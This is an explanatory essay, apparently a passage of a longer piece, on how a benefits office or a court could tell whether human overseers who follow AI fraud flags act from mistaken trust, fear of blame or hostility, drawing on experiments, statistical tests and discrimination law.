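The flag prevented 15 payments of fraudulent claims but caused 30 more freezes of honest ones, so whether it helped depends on how bad each error is. It did harm overall if the two errors are equally bad, but good if paying a fraudulent claim is three times as bad as freezing an honest one.

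Ben-Michael and colleagues make few assumptions. Whether the judge sees the advice must be random, or close to random after the analyst adjusts for recorded differences between cases. The advice must affect the defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so the defendant must not know whether the judge saw it. And seeing advice in one case must not change the judge's decisions in others. The researchers used only first arrests to make this last assumption more plausible. It could easily fail in the benefits office, where an overseer might learn from the visible flags which features the AI responds to, then look for them in the half of the claims where the flags are hidden.

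In Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0). But seeing it made no statistically significant difference to the overall rate of wrong decisions, the amount of unnecessary cash bail, or how often people committed new crimes after release on a signature bond. This was also true when white and non-white defendants, and men and women, were analyzed separately. These are interim results from around 40% of the trial's cases.

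No defendant's bail depended on the recommendation alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done without a judge. Even at the favourable end of that range, it would have caused more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The researchers prefer the judge to the recommendation if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime.

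This is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges did worse than an algorithm, because that study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. In Dane County, the recommendations were stricter than the judge, and a strict rule can cause a lot of unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants well.

### Why the effect of advice doesn't reveal motive

In this method, the analyst decides how to weigh the two kinds of error. If the advice makes decisions worse by that weighting, the judge may weigh the errors differently or may have misread the advice. The extra agreement in Dane County is just as ambiguous, since the judge might have trusted the recommendation, wanted protection from blame or been short of time.

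Comparing decisions with and without the flag can also miss hostility, if the hostility affects both equally. Suppose one overseer freezes 40% of southern claims out of spite, whether or not the flag is visible. The experiment will correctly show that the flag has no effect on this overseer. Another overseer means well but believes every flag, and freezes 10% of southern claims when the flags are hidden and 26% when they are visible. This 16-point effect makes the well-meaning overseer's result look more alarming than the spiteful one's.

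An office can therefore hide the advice to learn whether the AI contributed to a harmful pattern, but it has to change something else to learn why an overseer followed the advice.

### Errors that teachers left alone

Researchers can also plant a mistake in the advice and see who corrects it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the exercise deserved 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. For the rest, only one was right, so it deserved 2 and the grade was too lenient. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI.

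When the proposed grade was harsh, the teachers' own grades missed the fair grade by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.6 points, about 14% more, if they thought an AI had. The 22% that Goulas and colleagues report comes from a regression estimate of 0.3 points. When the proposed grade was lenient, whom or what the teachers thought it came from made no significant difference.

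Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. But teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They also gave the ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. Perhaps a strict grade from an AI seemed easier to defend.

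One-sided errors are weak evidence of hostility. An overseer who leaves false flags in place but catches the frauds the AI missed may look hostile to claimants. But the teachers had no apparent reason to dislike an anonymous student, and the AI label still led them to accept more harshness and no more leniency. It would be more suspicious if an overseer made such errors only on southern claims, though even that can come from a belief rather than hostility.

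The teachers most likely to defer to a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. An office that picks its keenest AI users as overseers may therefore not get the most critical overseers.

### Misleading confidence scores

Sometimes the AI's display gives people a good reason to trust a wrong answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that exactly half were right.

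In eight puzzles the confidence was well calibrated, with high confidence for right suggestions and low confidence for wrong ones. In seven it was reversed, and in the other five it was medium. Seeing the suggestions raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when confidence was calibrated, but by only 2 points when it was miscalibrated. Participants tended to accept wrong suggestions that came with high confidence and reject right ones that came with low confidence.

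Everybody solved the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so comparing confidence labels also means comparing different puzzles, and some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. A better test would randomly vary the confidence label on the same puzzle.

An overseer reviewing benefits claims could make similar mistakes. If the AI labels most of its mistaken flags on southern claims "high confidence" and most of those on northern claims "low confidence", someone who sensibly follows the labels will freeze more honest claims from the south. Their decisions might look prejudiced even if they never noticed the district. So the office should save the confidence label with each recommendation and compare claims with the same label.

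### A proposed combined experiment

None of these experiments measures overseers' beliefs about the AI's reliability for each group, plants errors, and then corrects the beliefs of a random half. The proposed design below does all three in the benefits office. As in earlier examples, 10% of claims in each district are fraudulent, and 64% of northern flags but only 31% of southern flags are correct. The office's rule is to freeze a claim only if the chance of fraud is at least 50%.

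1. **Ask about beliefs.** Every overseer estimates how many of 100 flagged claims, and how many of 100 unflagged claims, are fraudulent in each district. They also estimate how often their own judgment is right. The office rewards accurate answers.
2. **Plant known errors.** The office adds some closed claims with known answers to the normal workload. Some carry correct recommendations, some a false flag on an honest claim, and others no flag on a fraudulent claim. Each file has a northern and a southern version that are otherwise identical, and different overseers see each version. It must contain enough evidence for a careful reader to spot the error.
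3. **Correct the beliefs of a random half.** These overseers learn the true figures for each district. The others get an equally long notice about something else, and receive the figures when the experiment ends.
4. **Measure again.** Everyone repeats the estimates, and the office continues to plant errors for several months.

Planted claims avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the office knows the right answer whatever the overseer decides. The claims are closed, so a wrong decision doesn't cost anyone money. In the third step, the office randomises overseers rather than claims because an overseer who has learned the error rates for one claim will remember them for the next.

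The office has to disclose how many flagged claims prove fraudulent, because the AI's error rates alone may not be enough. An overseer might wrongly think that 30% of southern claims are fraudulent. On learning that the AI catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 20% of honest claims, this overseer could calculate a 63% chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent and keep freezing flagged claims.

Suppose that, after the disclosure, overseers freeze these shares of the honest claims with planted false flags:

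| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers without the figures | 22% | 55% |
| Overseers with the figures | 20% | 25% |

The disclosure reduced wrongful freezes in the south by 30 percentage points, which is good evidence that wrong beliefs caused much of the harm. The informed overseers still froze 25% of these southern claims, but they also froze 20% of the identical northern ones, perhaps because they read carelessly or wanted to avoid blame, so only 5 points are specific to the south. That gap could understate the difference in treatment, because an unprejudiced overseer who knows the figures has more reason to believe a northern flag than a southern one.

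If each half had 100 overseers and each overseer saw ten planted southern false flags, the standard error on the 30-point effect would be about 4 points, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between decisions by the same overseer. The 5-point remainder would be harder to distinguish from chance.

### What each motive predicts

| Motive | Belief about southern flags before disclosure | False southern flags frozen after disclosure | Further evidence |
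|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated trust | Too high | Far fewer | The overseer's estimate falls towards 31% |
| Wrong belief about southerners | Too high | Far fewer | Before disclosure, the overseer is also too suspicious of unflagged southern claims |
| Difficulty applying the figures | Right or wrong | About as many | Decisions improve if the office supplies a probability for each claim |
| Cover | About right | About as many | Freezes fall if the office promises not to blame anyone for overriding a flag |
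| Saving effort | Right or wrong | About as many | The overseer reads quickly and misses errors of both kinds in both districts |
| Hostility to southerners | About right, or falsely high | About as many | The overseer corrects the same false flags on northern claims, and catches southern frauds that the AI missed |

Overseers can keep making harmful decisions after the disclosure even if they aren't hostile, so the office could test whether they are following the advice to avoid blame. It could use a second coin toss to choose which overseers receive the promise about blame. If freezes drop equally in both districts among the overseers who receive it, fear of blame explains the freezes better than dislike of southerners does.

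Even experts may have difficulty applying the figures. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. In the benefits office, an overseer might notice a missing document and then count the AI's flag as separate evidence, even though the AI flagged the claim because the same document was missing. Knowing the correct error rates wouldn't prevent this double counting.

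The question about overseers' own judgment matters for a similar reason. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. An overconfident overseer may override good advice even when they know exactly how accurate the AI is. If they are more confident in their hunches about southerners than about others, their overrides could look like prejudice against southerners.

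### Threats to the proposal

Overseers may recognise planted claims by their old dates or an unfamiliar file format. A hostile overseer would then treat those claims fairly and real ones as before. The office could keep planted claims rare and tell everyone that the workload always includes some, without saying which. It should also ask overseers afterwards which claims they thought were planted, and compare their decisions on planted claims with those on similar real ones.

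Overseers may also disbelieve the figures or fail to take them in. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who noticed mistakes by an AI estimated its error rate at 24.4% on average if the researchers had warned them about errors and 20.5% if not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Specific figures might work better than a general warning, especially alongside real files that show where the AI went wrong. But if an overseer's estimate doesn't move from 64% towards 31%, the experiment hasn't corrected the belief, and continued freezing is weak evidence about their aims.

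If only some overseers accept the figures, the average effect understates the effect of accurate beliefs. Suppose 60% of the informed overseers accept them and the average fall is 30 points. The fall among those who accept them is 50 points (30 ÷ 0.6), assuming the figures don't affect anyone else's decisions. That assumption fails if overseers take the disclosure as a hint that management wants fewer freezes in the south. A hostile overseer might act on the hint too, and the office would wrongly attribute the improvement to better information.

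Informed overseers may also share the figures with colleagues in the uninformed half. Those colleagues will then improve too, and the measured effect will shrink. The office could randomise whole teams instead of individuals, but it would need more overseers for the same precision.

Low stakes limit most of the existing experiments. An average banker in the European Commission's study would have gained about 43 cents by following the generic AI, and a participant in human resources about 84 cents. The Greek teachers' reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey. Nobody in either study risked a complaint, a newspaper story or their job, so neither study could provide much evidence about people who follow an AI to protect themselves from blame. The proposed experiment would be more realistic because overseers would encounter the planted claims during normal work and believe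 that their decisions counted. But the office would have to promise not to punish anyone for their stated beliefs.

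## From a statistical pattern to a finding about one overseer

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm, but they couldn't reliably identify them. A benefits office investigating a complaint about one overseer has the same difficulty. If its overseers' thresholds are on average 5 points lower for southern claims, each overseer might have a 5-point double standard. Or one in ten might have a 50-point double standard and the others none, and then the average would be misleading about every overseer.

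So the office needs the overseer's own record, which is often too short to show much.

### How many cases one overseer needs

Suppose an overseer's long-run hit rate is 40% for northern claims and 30% for southern ones. The office wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and at most a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists. The number of frozen claims it needs from each district is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

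The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. An overseer who freezes 20 claims a month from each district would take about 18 months to reach that number, and by then the office may have changed the AI or its rules. To detect a gap of 5 points (35% against 30%), the office would need about 1,370 claims per district, which would take nearly six years to collect. With 100 claims per district, it would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting even the 10-point gap.

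These figures are for a simple comparison of hit rates, which inframarginality can distort no matter how many cases there are. The office should analyse flagged and unflagged claims separately, which means it needs this many of each.

### Testing 200 overseers at once

If the office tests 200 unbiased overseers at the 5% level, it should expect to flag 10 of them, about half for bias against the north and half for bias against the south.

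Now suppose that 20 of the 200 have the 10-point gap and 180 have none. The table shows roughly whom different rules would flag:

| Rule | Biased overseers flagged | Unbiased overseers flagged | Unbiased share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level, 100 frozen claims per district | 6 | 9 | 60% |
| 5% level, 353 per district | 16 | 9 | 36% |
| 5% level twice, with 353 new claims per district the second time | 13 | fewer than 1 | 3% |
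| False-discovery control at 10%, 353 per district | 10 | 1 | 9% |

As with the AI's flags, the false alarms add up because most people are innocent.

False-discovery control limits the expected share of false accusations among the people flagged. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The office calculates a p-value for each overseer, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05% (10% ÷ 200), the second with 0.1%, the third with 0.15% and so on. It then flags everyone up to and including the last person whose p-value is within its limit. Here the cutoff is about 0.55%, and the procedure misses half the biased overseers. Testing people again on new claims works better in this example but takes another 18 months.

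Shrinkage corrects the size of the estimated gaps. The overseer with the largest gap out of 200 has probably had some bad luck as well, so the office should pull the estimate towards the average:

estimate = average + *w* × (observed gap − average), where *w* = *V* / (*V* + *s*²)

*V* is the variance of the true gaps across overseers, and *s* is the standard error of this overseer's gap. Suppose the true gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one overseer's observed gap is 15 points. With 100 frozen claims per district, *s* is 6.7 points and the estimate of the true gap shrinks to about 5 points. With 353 claims, *s* is 3.6 points and the estimate is about 10.

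Shrunken estimates are a good way to choose whose files to read first. I'd be much more hesitant to discipline somebody based on one, because it depends partly on how their colleagues behave. An overseer in a team with a bad average would get a worse estimate than someone with an identical record in a better team, which is statistical discrimination.

### Florida's speeding tickets

Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, had enough data to study individual officers of the Florida Highway Patrol, who worked without AI. The fine for driving 10 miles per hour over the limit was about $75 higher than the fine for 9, and officers often wrote 9 on the ticket to spare faster drivers the higher fine. Their summary for Econofact, *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), reports that 34% of white drivers' tickets were for exactly 9 over, compared with 25% of minority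 drivers'.

Minority drivers might have been driving faster, and the tickets don't record the original speed. But about a third of officers almost never gave the discount, so their tickets show how fast the drivers they stopped were going. Goncalves and Mello used these officers as a benchmark. If a lenient officer writes 9 on 45% of white drivers' tickets and 33% of minority drivers', while strict officers working in similar places and times write it on 1% of both, the lenient officer's gap is 12 points. The comparison assumes that lenient and strict officers ticket similar drivers, and the drivers' recorded characteristics supported this.

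Goncalves and Mello estimated that 42% of officers discriminated. In an earlier version with 1,591 officers (Goncalves and Mello, 2018), they estimated 41%, with another 7% favouring minority drivers. The officers' gaps had a standard deviation of 6.8 points and an average standard error of only 1.4 points, so shrinkage hardly changed the results. That standard error looks low to me, because the average officer had about 700 tickets, and my rough calculation for a lenient officer with that many gives 3 or 4 points. Even with an error that large, chance would account for less than half of the variation.

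The 42% applies to the force as a whole. The method estimates which mixture of true gaps would best explain all the observed gaps, which it can do without identifying the officers who discriminate. If that share were the only evidence against an officer, the officer would more likely than not be innocent.

The 2018 version also tested whether a police department could identify the officers early. In their first 100 tickets, 398 officers showed statistically significant discrimination, but 32.2% of them showed no significant discrimination over their whole record. A much stricter cutoff reduced this share only to 28%. The early test also missed more than half of the officers whose full records showed discrimination. In the online appendix to the published article, Goncalves and Mello find that 200 early tickets predict later behaviour no better than 100, which suggests that some officers really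 change. They recommend using early results to choose officers for training, and warn against using them for discipline.

They also say that they measure discriminatory practice, not the animus behind it, so an officer who despises minority drivers but never gives anyone a discount counts as non-discriminatory. They still argue that the lenient officers' gaps reflect taste, because an officer who already knows a driver's speed has less need to use race as a clue. Officers seemed to give discounts partly to keep drivers from contesting tickets in court, but this couldn't explain the racial gap.

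The benefits office can record the AI's recommendation for every claim, whereas Florida's tickets omit the original speeds. But a flag doesn't establish fraud the way a driver's speed establishes speeding. Identifying individual overseers may also do less good than the office hopes. According to Econofact, removing the 5% of officers with the worst gaps would barely reduce the overall disparity, while moving lenient officers to areas with more minority drivers would almost eliminate it.

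### Thresholds and legal intent

Even a perfectly measured threshold shows only how an overseer trades one error against another, while legal intent concerns what the overseer was trying to do and what they were aware of.

The Model Penal Code, a template that has influenced the criminal law of many American states, distinguishes four degrees of fault. People act with purpose if they want to cause the result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain that they will cause it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Most wrongful freezes wouldn't be crimes, but an employer can use the same distinctions. Suppose the office's rule is to freeze claims only at a 50% chance of fraud, and 31% of southern flags are correct:

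| An overseer who freezes every flagged southern claim | Closest degree of fault |
|---|---|
| wants southerners to lose their money | Purpose |
| knows the 31% figure and wants cover | Recklessness, or arguably knowledge |
| suspects that the flags are poor and avoids the error reports | Recklessness, or knowledge if a court finds wilful blindness |
| believes the figure is 64% because they never read the guidance | Negligence |
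| believes the figure is 64% because the office told them so | Probably none |

Knowing over-reliance, in the second row, is hard to classify because the result depends on whether one considers a single claim or all of them. Each flagged claimant has a 69% chance of being honest, which is a serious risk but not a practical certainty. Over 260 flagged claims, though, the overseer can be practically certain of harming many honest people. I think recklessness describes most cases better, since a complaint usually concerns one person. Whether the risk was unjustifiable depends on the office's rule, because freezing a claim with a 31% chance of dishonesty would be permissible if the rule set the threshold at 25%.

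An outcome test can't choose between these rows, as all five overseers have the same record.

### Discrimination law in the United States

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) explains that American law deals with two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Living in the south of a city is not a protected characteristic, so a claimant would have to connect the district to race or another characteristic that is.

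Disparate treatment is broader than taste-based discrimination in that it includes an overseer who is harsher on Black claimants because of accurate statistics. That overseer has no taste for discrimination but still treats people differently because of their race. The law is narrower in another respect. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that unconstitutional discrimination requires acting at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Someone who knows that the AI wrongly accuses one racial group more often, and follows it anyway to save effort, probably does not discriminate in this sense.

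A disparate-impact claim could cover this case because it doesn't require proof of intent, but the federal government has retreated from such claims. Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, made them a low priority for federal agencies. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The order could not repeal the disparate-impact rules that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, so a rejected job applicant can still sue. Benefit claimants are in a weaker position because, since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals have not been able to sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations and have depended on federal agencies to enforce them.

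### What courts make of statistics

In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the underrepresentation of Mexican Americans on Texas grand juries, the Supreme Court noted that chance is a doubtful explanation when the expected and observed numbers differ by more than two or three standard deviations. Two standard deviations is roughly the 5% level, which would flag about 10 of 200 unbiased overseers. The standard makes more sense for testing one institution already under suspicion than for screening a whole workforce.

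Courts tend to find statistics more persuasive when somebody can also describe what happened. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government combined figures on a trucking company's hiring with testimony about more than 40 specific incidents, and the Court found a pattern of discrimination.

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia relied on a study that found killers of white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as killers of Black people. The Court assumed that the study was valid but upheld his sentence, because he hadn't proved that the decision makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. That objection is weaker when the evidence is an overseer's own record, because one person made all the decisions. But the record still wouldn't establish why the overseer froze a particular claim.

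Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. An investigator can change one fact about an applicant and run the algorithm again, which is impossible with a human decision-maker. When people can override the algorithm, good records of the overrides narrow the search to those decisions, but people may still lie about their reasons or not know them.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

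The European Union requires safeguards in advance. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override that output.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The requirements for compliance are also unclear. According to the European Parliament's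 *AI Act* timeline, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, although over-reliance also depends on the overseer's motivation and workplace. They expect the duty to be hard to enforce because proving over-reliance often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Even if investigators establish that a frozen claim was honest, one mistake proves little, because a flag that is right 64% of the time will still often be wrong.

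The Act does not directly set liability rules, but Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, note that naming a human overseer makes it easier to hold that person liable. A warning about automation bias could have a similar effect, because an overseer who has signed a form acknowledging the risk will find it harder to claim they never thought of it. That might turn a finding of negligence into one of recklessness. But a general warning is weak evidence of recklessness, because someone can know that people over-rely on AI without knowing that only 31% of southern flags are correct.

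### An overseer who knows the test

A hostile overseer who knows that the office compares average hit rates can arrange to pass. Suppose this overseer freezes 100 northern claims, each with a 60% chance of fraud. In the south, the overseer freezes 50 blatant cases with a 90% chance of fraud, then adds 30 claims from people they want to hurt, with no particular evidence against them:

| | North | South: blatant cases | South: targets | South: total |
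|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 100 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Fraudulent | 60 | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 90% | 10% | 60% |

The average hit rates are identical, even though 27 of the 30 targets were honest. The blatant frauds keep the southern hit rate high enough to hide exactly 30 targets, and a 31st would push it below 60%. Sending overseers their hit rates each month helps honest overseers learn, but it also lets this overseer work out how many more people they can target.

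The office could catch this by separating flagged from unflagged claims. If the AI didn't flag the 30 targets, they will show up as overrides, all in the south, with a hit rate of only 10%. A comparison with a colleague who handles similar claims might also reveal them. The overseer's best response is to choose targets whom the AI has wrongly flagged, since those freezes look like obedience. The overseer could also stop freezing claims and instead lose southerners' documents or leave their calls unanswered, which wouldn't affect any hit rate. So the office should keep some checks unannounced and follow up complaints about things other than freezes.

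### A single disaster

All these tests need many comparable decisions, but some of the worst outcomes come from a single decision. For example, an AI helping to run a power grid might recommend cutting power to part of a city during a storm. If the overseer approves, a hospital could lose power and patients could die.

The approval shows only that the overseer's estimate of the risk was no higher than the risk they were willing to accept. They may have put the chance of deaths at 0.1% and been willing to accept 1%, or put it at 60% and not cared. The deaths don't show which is true, because a reasonable decision can turn out terribly. One approval is too few to calculate a hit rate, and a thousand routine approvals in good weather are not comparable to it.

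Investigators therefore have to reconstruct what this person knew and wanted. The main evidence would be:

- the AI's recommendation, as it appeared on the screen, and any warnings beside it
- logs of what the overseer opened, what they dismissed and how long they took
- their training records, and any earlier reports of similar errors by the AI
- messages, payments or disputes that might suggest a motive
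- testimony from the overseer and colleagues

If the overseer opened a map that marked the hospital, it is harder to believe they didn't know about it. Approval after four seconds suggests carelessness, or a decision made beforehand. A log can't prove somebody read what was on the screen, and witnesses who know the outcome may remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. A message the overseer sent the day before, saying they wanted the hospital to lose power, would be far stronger evidence of purpose.

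Investigators could also show the same screen to 20 other overseers who don't know what happened. If 18 of them approve the recommendation, it would be hard to call the original decision negligent. But the overseer might still have wanted the deaths and been glad that the AI recommended the cut. To run this experiment, the operator must have kept the AI version and the data it used that night. Kleinberg and colleagues propose a legal duty to store such material for discrimination cases, and the argument for such a duty seems at least as strong here.
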